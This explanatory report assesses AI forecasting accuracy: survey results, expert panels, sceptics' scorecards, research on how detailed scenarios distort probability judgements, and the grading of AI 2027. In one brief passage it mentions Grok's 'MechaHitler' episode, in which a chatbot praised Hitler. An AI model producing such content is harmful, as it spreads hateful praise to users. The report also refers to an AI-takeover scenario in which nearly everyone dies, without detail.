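These people were not typical. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes these views as fairly common among people who work on AI safety. The people who write and read AI scenarios probably hold similar views.

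| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
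| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents forecast benchmark scores well, though they overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on Cybench. AI Futures Project found that *AI 2027* also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified.

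The 40% forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect, but news that came out while the survey was open raised it considerably. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a model called o3 and reported that it had scored 24% on the test. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) notes that this was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered later gave higher forecasts.

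The forecasters did worst on revenue, although the deadline was only a year away. Many expected revenue to double or triple. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure, since the three companies were probably earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than a quarter of the error.

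Ajeya Cotra, whose work on computing costs Kokotajlo had used in 2021, came third in the survey and made the same mistake. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had "completely bombed" the revenue question by predicting about $17 billion. She had also overestimated scores on almost every benchmark. She noted that the usual complaint is the opposite, that forecasters underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

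The remaining questions were about whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings of its models. The forecasters gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise to "high". In spring 2025, AI Digest expected to leave that question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system. In the final results, the graders judged the answer to be yes, so the forecast counted as a miss instead of being excluded.

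### LEAP and Todd's comparison

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which will survey AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly for three years. In the nine months to the survey of April and May 2026, the experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026).

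The panel has had problems with wording too. One early question asked panelists to predict how many of their fellow panelists would later choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. It corrected the text after readers objected on the forum page for its *Introducing LEAP*.

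Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared his forecasts with those of other groups. The table combines his figures with one of Cotra's forecasts from January 2026. The percentages next to METR's time horizon are success rates.

| Measure | Forecast for end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd 32%, most others lower | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
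| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | Todd 23%, most others lower | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most people 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| 50% time horizon | Cotra 24 hours | Looked too low to her by early March 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. He includes himself in the criticism, although three of his five formal forecasts landed inside his stated ranges or seem likely to. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may even have been too high.

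He gives two main reasons for his errors. Early in 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how scores rise on a hard test. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just begun to score can improve very quickly.

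The FrontierMath results support the optimists most strongly. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest respondents correctly predicted a score of 40% by the end of that year. More than six months later, most LEAP panelists expected less than 32% by the end of 2026, a much worse forecast even though they had more recent information.

### Fast predictions that failed

Many optimists were also wrong about 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of public statements, found that most of the predictions it graded were too optimistic about AI. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that he expected this in 2026.

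Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The reviewer marked this false "in the relevant sense", because lines of code are a poor measure of who is doing the work. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year, which he defined as a program that could prove theorems as well as he could. One enthusiast on X predicted that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another predicted a score of 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam, but the best model scored 37.2%.

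The reviewer warns that bold statements about next year tend to come from the people who expect the most from AI. A collection of such statements therefore makes optimists look like worse forecasters than they are, just as the fame of a successful scenario makes its author look like a better one.

Todd thinks company leaders, unlike almost everyone else, were a little too optimistic. He suggests that when a leader promised something in six months, readers should have expected it in six to 18. This rule is generous, because if it also applies to longer periods, a promise for next year can't be counted as wrong for three years. Musk's statement from 2024 therefore couldn't yet be counted as wrong in 2026.

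Forecasts about jobs have probably been the least reliable. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that within five years computers would read medical scans better than any radiologist and the profession would disappear. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece that argues against regulating AI, quotes his explanation. AI made scans cheaper to read, but hospitals responded by doing more of them. Hinton had also based his idea of the job on one former student, who disliked people and only interpreted scans. For these reasons, his prediction about the profession could have been wrong even if his prediction about the software had been entirely right.

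### The sceptics' scorecards

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked on AI since the 1970s, published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human space travel. Many take the form "no earlier than" a certain year. He has promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judges that the predictions held up well but were a little too optimistic overall, although many readers had found them very pessimistic in 2018.

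Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, and that someone had already published the key paper behind it. Both predictions came true, though he admits that he was lucky with the date. He did not foresee language models, and a reader of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario would have known far more about what was coming than a reader of Brooks's list.

Brooks was better on how slowly machines spread into the physical world. He argues that research, hype, deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people make mistakes when they treat them as one. Driverless taxis are his main example. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars blocked junctions because they were waiting for remote staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. Brooks has a separate category for technologies that seem to work without people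 but still need them.

Even here he did not foresee the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which he calls very surprising. The total rose from 46 by the start of 2018 to 582 by the start of 2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) says he has stopped updating the tables of 2018 predictions, partly because few dates remain and partly because many things have gone in directions nobody expected.

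In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. The yearly review also marked correct his prediction that no single AI would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Predictions that something difficult won't happen within a year are usually safe, so a score of 16 out of 17 is less impressive than it sounds. Marcus did worse when he called a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, "pure fantasy". With that forecast, Schmidt was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics that followed.

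Sceptics have been right so far that AI would have little effect on the economy, but most of the people they disagree with expected the same. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, says that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, but asks where the growth and the job losses are. Most forecasters expected little economic effect by now. So did Todd, who agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario also had no acceleration in world growth by 2026.

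### Comparing like with like

These results partly support Kokotajlo's remark that "sensible moderates" keep getting "wrecked". Moderates were badly wrong about test scores, and often about revenue. They did much better on jobs and growth, and even they were too optimistic about construction. But the results are weak evidence that bullish storytellers make better forecasters, because most of the comparisons are between different kinds of forecast.

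*AI 2027* gives its largest AI company revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual revenue was about $65 billion a year. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by December, which implies at least $45 billion for the larger of the two. That is hardly more cautious than forecasting $38 billion three months earlier. However, the superforecasters probably gave their figure later, when they knew more, and it was a median, while the scenario's figure was modal.

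When forecasters are judged on a single question, the choice of deadline can also decide which forecaster scores better. In 2024 Aidan McLau, an AI enthusiast, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.36, while a sceptic who said 3% would have scored 0.0009. If both had instead given those probabilities for any AI solving one by the end of 2026, and if the proof from September holds up, McLau would score 0.16 and the sceptic 0.94.

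Benchmarks also make up too much of the evidence. Surveys include many benchmark questions because they are easy to score, and forecasters have been too cautious about benchmarks more often than about anything else. In an AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures, according to an earlier analysis by Open Philanthropy. A survey with more questions about the economy could easily have made the moderates look better.

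People who follow AI closely also predict some subjects better than others. The State of AI Report gives itself 75% for its predictions about the AI industry, with half credit for partial hits, but only 44% for hardware and 38% for geopolitics, the last based on just four predictions. The report grades its own predictions, as do Todd, Brooks and Marcus, and all four also chose which predictions to make.

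In a fair comparison, the scenario writers and the moderates would answer the same questions on the same day. They would give full probability distributions covering several deadlines, so that nobody could win through one lucky date. Someone from neither group would choose the questions in advance, with as many about construction, politics and jobs as about test scores, and someone else would grade the answers. The results would include everyone who took part, and there would be enough unrelated questions for luck to even out.

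The AI 2025 survey comes closest to this. Three members of the AI Futures Project took part under their own names. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo came 8th among the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement. All three did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than most people expected, and on public concern, which grew more slowly than expected. They did worst on questions where they had expected too much progress.

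These are good results, but they come from a dozen or so questions over one year. Staff could keep their names off the published rankings, and Lifland did so because he chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so the rankings are evidence that these three people forecast well, but not that people who expect human-level AI early generally do.

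## What experiments show about detailed stories and probability

The forecasters in those surveys and tournaments mostly answered one question at a time. A scenario's reader has to judge a whole chain of events, which is usually much less likely than it feels. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty such steps, it is about 1%.

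This arithmetic follows from the conjunction rule: two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A). A happens in every future where A and B both happen, so adding B to a story can exclude some futures but can't add any. In *AI 2027*, China steals the leading American company's AI model in early 2027. A reader might have given a 10% chance that anyone would steal such a model that year, 6% that China would, and 2% that China would do it in the first few months.

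Yet the extra details can make the theft easier to believe. "Somebody steals the model" leaves a reader wondering who would do it and why. In the scenario, China is well behind and the American company is close to automating programming, so the motive is obvious. Someone who judges a story by how well its parts fit together may become more convinced with each detail, even though each detail makes the story less likely.

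### Floods, Poland and a coloured die

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman found this mistake among students and professional forecasters. In April 1982 they asked 245 Canadian students to estimate the chances of several events in 1983. Some students saw only an outcome, and others saw the same outcome with a possible cause. That July, they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts.

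| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | A California earthquake causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The USA and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

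The percentages are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very high answers than ordinary averages are. In each pair, people gave the longer version a higher probability, although it can't be more likely than the shorter one. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause had already happened. A diplomatic break is quite likely after an invasion of Poland, and thinking about this raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen.

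Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so nobody gave contradictory answers. A more charitable explanation is that the longer version may have made some people realise that a Soviet invasion of Poland, which was under martial law in 1982, was a serious possibility. They would have been right to give a higher number, and the error would lie with the people who saw the short question and failed to think of Poland. This explanation also fits the smaller effect for oil, since a big fall in consumption makes most people think of high prices anyway.

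But that explanation doesn't work for another of their experiments. Students considered 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. They could bet on the sequence red-green-red-red-red or on the same sequence with an extra green at the start, and would win $25 if their choice appeared. The longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does too. Even so, 65% of the students who played for real money chose the longer one, apparently because it had a more typical share of greens.

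A motive can have the same effect as a cause. When 171 students ranked possible findings of a police investigation, "killed one of his employees" ranked higher if the sentence continued "to prevent him from talking to the police". Tversky and Kahneman found that the added motive had this effect when it was reasonable, fairly likely and not obvious. Good scenario writers look for the same kind of cause, one that readers hadn't thought of but that immediately makes sense to them.

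Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, as they acknowledged, so the results don't measure how often people make them in ordinary life. They also found a simple way to reduce the errors. When students estimated the percentage of men who had had a heart attack and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group a higher figure. When the question asked for the number of men out of 100, only 25% did. A reader of *AI 2027* could try something similar by imagining 100 possible futures and estimating how many include China stealing the model, then how many include it doing so by early 2027.

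### Imagining an outcome

Merely imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

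Some of the students also had to explain the event they imagined, and this made no further difference. If that holds for longer stories, readers may respond partly to how easily they can picture a future and not only to the reasons for expecting it. The lack of an effect on the season record suggests some caution, though, because imagining a vivid event may change predictions of that event more than predictions of a number.

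Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter tested the effect on behaviour in 1982, when cable television was about to arrive in Tempe, Arizona. They had some householders listen to a description of its benefits and others imagine themselves enjoying those benefits. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 47% of the second. This doesn't show that the second group made a mistake, because some of them may have correctly concluded that they would enjoy having cable.

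Philip Tetlock had experts work through scenarios about the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100% (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). Suppose an expert gives Quebec a 20% chance of leaving Canada. She then considers three ways it might leave, finds each fairly believable, and gives them 12%, 10% and 13%. Her total for leaving is now 35%, although she has learned nothing new about Quebec. If she does the same for the ways it might stay, her probabilities will add up to more than 100%.

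The effect was greater among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who drew on many ideas and were generally his better forecasters. They seem to have been more willing to see some merit in each story, so open-mindedness may not protect readers of AI scenarios from the same effect.

All these experiments measured how stories change people's judgement, so they don't show whether a particular AI scenario is accurate. A vivid story might raise a reader's estimate of an event's probability from 2% to 5% when a well-informed estimate would be 20%. None of the experiments used anything like *AI 2027*. A long scenario gives readers more to picture than a sentence about Poland, but also far more evidence and many more chances to find something wrong.

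### One story against several

Companies that plan with scenarios usually write several, partly to make managers less sure of themselves. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple scenario development*, found some evidence that this works. MBA students forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share and gave a range around each forecast. People usually make such ranges too narrow, but the students widened theirs after using several scenarios.

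Schoemaker suggested that scenarios use one bias to counter another. A manager who expects oil to cost between $60 and $80 might take $120 more seriously after reading a detailed story about a war in the Gulf. The details make the story less likely, but they also make her notice an outcome she had ignored. She may just raise her forecast if she reads only that story, but if she also reads about a recession that pushes the price down to $35, her range may widen in both directions.

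Several stories can widen people's ranges and still distort their probabilities, because each story makes one outcome easier to imagine. That helps when people have overlooked unusual outcomes, but it hurts when they have to divide 100% among outcomes that all now seem more likely.

The evidence that considering several scenarios reduces overconfidence is mixed. Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges simply by thinking again. *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996) reports an experiment with a control group. Its 186 subjects read no scenarios, one or two, then forecast a quantity such as the murder rate in Chicago over the next 50 years. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

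The two results can be reconciled because Kuhn and Sniezek measured confidence separately from the uncertainty people expressed in their ranges. A forecaster could give a wider range and also be more confident that it was right.

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied experts, including transport executives and government planners, in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. At a workshop in an American port, each expert worked through one scenario for the next 30 years and judged 15 possible investments. Their judgements shifted towards investments that suited the scenario. When experts changed their minds about an investment that their group considered useful in the scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. The experts' own votes helped decide which investments counted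 as useful, so the result is a little circular.

After the experts compared all the scenarios, 69% of their judgements differed from their initial ones, but their average confidence barely changed, from 0.811 to 0.814. In another workshop, the share of recommendations for the least flexible kind of investment fell from 65% to 50%. If readers of AI scenarios respond the same way, reading several stories might lead them to prefer plans that work in more than one future, even if they feel just as confident as before. These workshops had no control groups either.

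*When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) reports one of the few experiments on whether scenarios make forecasts more accurate. The researchers gave 68 business students 20 weeks of sales figures for each of six imaginary products and asked them to forecast the next week's sales. Some students also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product. The forecasts of students who read the scenarios missed the correct value of 125 by about 24 units on average, compared with 17 for students who saw only the figures. The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either.

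When the latest sales figure was high, students seemed to believe the optimistic scenario and ignore the other. Readers of AI forecasts run a similar risk if they believe the fast story after an impressive new model and the slow one after a disappointing release. But the sales figures in the experiment were random numbers around a fixed average, so the scenarios contained no useful information and could only distract, whereas a scenario written by someone who knows the subject might help.

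Seeing two opposite scenarios can even make people's forecasts more extreme. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019) describes two experiments in which people forecast product sales and a stock index, assuming that a best or worst case came true. People who had also seen the opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them. Lifland told Filan that his team gave *AI 2027* two endings partly because they worried that a single one would make them look too confident. The experimental results may not apply to AI scenarios, but they give a reason to doubt that a second ending makes readers more cautious.

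The two endings also can't do much to widen a reader's range of dates, because the story splits only after AI has automated programming. Widening that range would require an equally detailed story in which progress slows down.

### How scenario writers defend the method

Kokotajlo has conceded that scenario writers don't expect a detailed story to come true in full. Lifland told Filan that his team wanted *AI 2027* to be as plausible as a story with that much detail could be. For example, the team had to choose specific goals for the AI systems, and he recalled giving their choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. They included it because a vague statement, though safer, would have been less useful.

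Tversky and Kahneman made a similar point about ordinary forecasts. "Inflation will be between 3% and 12%" is more likely to be right than "between 6% and 9%", but the second forecast may be more useful because it is more precise. Giving up some probability for detail is reasonable as long as readers don't mistake the detail for extra evidence.

The writers can also argue that a scenario is one draw from many possible futures. Whatever happens will include many details that would have seemed very unlikely beforehand, so the low probability of the exact scenario isn't a good objection to it. On this view, readers should ask how close the scenario came to what happened. If ten independent predictions each have an 80% chance of being right, all ten will be right only 11% of the time, but at least seven will be right 88% of the time.

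This works less well when later events depend on earlier ones. If one failed step prevents everything after it, on average only 3.6 steps of the same ten-step story will come true, compared with eight if the steps are independent. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario could be wrong about propaganda and still right about chatbots, because neither depended much on the other. The second half of *AI 2027* is much closer to a single chain, since nearly everything in it follows from the automation of AI research.

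Closeness is also hard to define. The two endings of *AI 2027* share most of their events, but nearly everyone dies in one and humans keep control in the other. A grader who counted matching details could score either ending highly even if it was wrong about humanity's fate, which is what most readers care about.

A single scenario shows little about the range of possible outcomes. Weather forecasters run their models dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions and judge their uncertainty by how much the results differ. A reader with only one scenario can't make that comparison. *AI 2027* also wasn't a random sample of possible futures, because it mostly follows what seemed likeliest on the important points.

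The best defence of the method is probably that writers learn from it. Kokotajlo told Collier that writing out a possibility in detail can make it seem less plausible, because "you can't fix the plot holes", or more plausible, because each step turns out to make sense. He also thinks stories help people who argue in abstractions such as "fast versus slow takeoff" find out whether they actually disagree.

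Lifland, for example, told Filan that his team tried for some time to write a hopeful ending in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because it required countries to cooperate in ways they found implausible. By trying, they learned which political assumptions a good outcome might depend on.

It is less clear how far such a failure should lower anyone's estimate of a good outcome. Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios make an outcome reached through a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. Countries might cooperate after an accident, a change of leader, a spy scandal or something nobody has imagined. Each might make an unconvincing story, but the chance that at least one of them leads to cooperation could be fairly high.

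### Several routes to one outcome

The same problem can make a sceptic's arithmetic misleading. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in *AI 2027* gives the probability of that story, but superhuman AI could arrive in other ways. Suppose there are four independent ten-step routes to it, each with an 11% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 37%. If the routes instead share their first five steps, the chance falls to 26%, still more than twice that of any single route.

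Multiplying probabilities also gives a wrong estimate when people forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. He gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each one, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination, though a single result can't prove that 2% was wrong. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance in the sixth should be higher than 50%.

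AI forecasts have the same structure. If AI has already automated programming and begun to design useful experiments, the next step in automating research is more likely than it looks today. A critic can make almost anything look improbable by listing many steps and giving each a modest-sounding 70% chance, since multiplying ten of those probabilities gives less than 3%.

Listing more routes can also inflate an estimate, and Tetlock's experts pushed their totals above 100% in much the same way. Anyone who adds up the ways superhuman AI could arrive by 2030 should spend as much effort on the ways it could fail to, such as a shortage of electricity, a collapse in investment, a ban, or unexpectedly hard research problems. The probabilities that it does and doesn't arrive by then must add up to 100%.

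## How AI 2027 and Situational Awareness are scoring so far

The first dated chapter of *AI 2027* covers mid-2025, so AI Futures Project could start grading the scenario within a year of publication. In February 2026, it graded the predictions and also treated the scenario as a forecasting tool. The method is to write a detailed account of the future, wait to see whether events roughly follow it, and then move the remaining dates to match the speed of events so far.

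The pace multiplier is the actual speed of progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means progress is as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, by Claude Opus 4.1. That is a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13, or a multiplier of about 0.19 if every point represents the same amount of progress.

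A multiplier can also compare times, though the grader has some choice of formula even for a single prediction. In the story, the leading company's valuation rises from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, so two months of the story took six months. That gives a multiplier of about 0.33, but Lifland mentioned in a discussion on Second Thoughts that the team used 0.44.

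| Measure | In *AI 2027* | Team's finding in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18bn | About $20bn |
| First $500bn valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Two versions of the curve | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Computing power | Steady growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
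| AI's speed-up of software research | 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | Well behind |

The exception for computing power may be important. The team's best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. But companies disclose so little about training that the team was very unsure.

The AI 2027 team compared growth in the time horizon with two curves. The time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's April 2025 model in which AI matches the best programmers by March 2027. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as the steeper curve in the graph the team originally shared, which contained an error.

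A physicist who blogs as titotal had criticised that graph in 2025 because it didn't match the model. His deeper objection was that the model's dates depended far too little on how capable AI currently was. This happens whenever each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 90% as long. Ten doublings, which multiply the horizon by about a thousand, would take 26 months, and twenty, which multiply it by about a million, would take 35. So if AI's horizon today were a thousand times shorter, superhuman programming would arrive only nine months later.

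This objection is strong against the forecast dates, but it doesn't affect most of the grading, which compares the story with events. The team has since partly accepted the objection, and by August 2026 was looking for alternatives to the time horizon because people disagreed so much about the shape of the curve.

### Averages and projections

The team calculated its 65% figure by sorting 15 numerical predictions into categories, averaging within each category, and then combining the categories. The result ranged from 58% to 66% depending on the method. When the team weighted every prediction equally instead, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

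The results differ mainly because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. If those seven had averaged 100%, the other eight would have averaged about 53%. The team preferred to count computing power as one category because it was much surer how much computing power there would be than what AI could do with a given amount. That reason is sensible, and the method gave the team a lower score.

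The choice makes a big difference to the projected dates. *AI 2027* begins in April 2025, and its takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence runs from January 2027 (21 months in) to December 2027 (32 months in). At 65% of the story's pace, the takeoff would begin after 21 / 0.65 = 32 months and end after 32 / 0.65 = 49 months.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | November 2029 |
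| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | March 2028 |

The team raised its estimate to about 75% in July 2026 and to between 70% and 90% in August. Those revisions alone moved the start of the projected takeoff from the end of 2027 to between March and October 2027.

However, these projections assume that one multiplier applies to the whole scenario. The team expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years. To account for this, it first set its newer forecasting model to produce the takeoff at the dates implied by a 65% pace, with no slowdown in those inputs. When it added the slowdown, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model leaves out the possibility that AI will help design better chips, which would bring the end of the takeoff forward.

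The multiplier is most useful for the part of the scenario that continues existing trends, because a takeoff driven by AI research could move at a very different speed than benchmarks and revenue did in 2025.

### Claims without numbers

The team judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace, but didn't publish a count. *AI 2027* predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but few people would use them. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, fits that description well. The scenario also suggested that coding agents would work more independently and take instructions through Slack or Teams. They did begin to work more independently, but didn't often take instructions that way.

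Some of the other correct predictions were very easy to make. *AI 2027* describes a company that trains its model to follow a written specification of good behaviour, and the team admits that companies were already doing this when the scenario came out.

AI 2027's clearest error was putting the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The team found that the top American companies were only about zero to two months apart. One reader asked which company was supposed to be in the lead, since each was ahead in different areas. AI had also helped much more with coding than with the rest of AI research.

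The scenario may also have been wrong about bad behaviour. It has no incidents in late 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless users provoke them. The team wondered whether Grok's "MechaHitler" episode, in which the chatbot praised Hitler, should count against this. Users had encouraged only some of the behaviour.

Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, made the best-known outside assessment of these results. He argued that the overall score of 65% was misleading because the most important measure, how much AI speeds up its own development, had scored only 17%.

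Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% came mostly from revising their estimate of the starting point. An invented example shows how a mistake about the starting point can look like slow progress. Suppose the scenario has AI making research 10% faster at first and 40% faster a year later, but the team then estimates that the true figure a year later is 15%. Measured from the scenario's starting point, the speed-up rose by 5 points instead of 30, or 17% of the predicted increase. But if the true starting figure was zero, it rose by 15 points, half the predicted increase.

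Newman accepted the explanation and corrected his post. He had also cited 80% as the score for revenue, but that was the average of the revenue and valuation scores. Since valuation scored 44%, revenue must have scored about 116%. By the time of the 2026 discussion, Lifland thought valuations had caught up too. *AI 2027* had predicted a valuation of about $1 trillion for April 2026, and he cited private trading prices that valued both Anthropic and OpenAI slightly above that. A reader who preferred official valuations objected that OpenAI's was $852 billion.

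Newman's more general doubt still stands after these corrections. He thought revenue was extremely high for such a young technology but low compared with what benchmark scores suggested AI could do. If he was right, companies are having trouble getting useful work out of models that test well, and high benchmark scores overstate how closely events are following the scenarios.

His assessment was not fully independent, because he used the team's own figures. The team also chose the predictions, the formula and the categories. Several of its choices lowered the score, though, and it published its calculations in a spreadsheet, so anyone who disagrees with those choices can redo the calculations.

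### The authors' changing dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The medians in the table are for different milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build because the company would have to prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI.

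| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attribute the April shift mostly to faster progress in coding. They had thought the time horizon was doubling every five and a half months, but after seeing new models and METR's revised tests, Kokotajlo changed this to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one. At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone brings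 the milestone forward by about six months. Their new forecasts also drew on the earlier scenario, since they cited its 65% grade, which implied an Automated Coder in 2028.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a simpler method in August. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 2 means programmers get twice as much done. The method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals until AI can replace the programmers.

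Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. His present uplift of 2 was a compromise between very different results. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had given an average of 4 in a survey.

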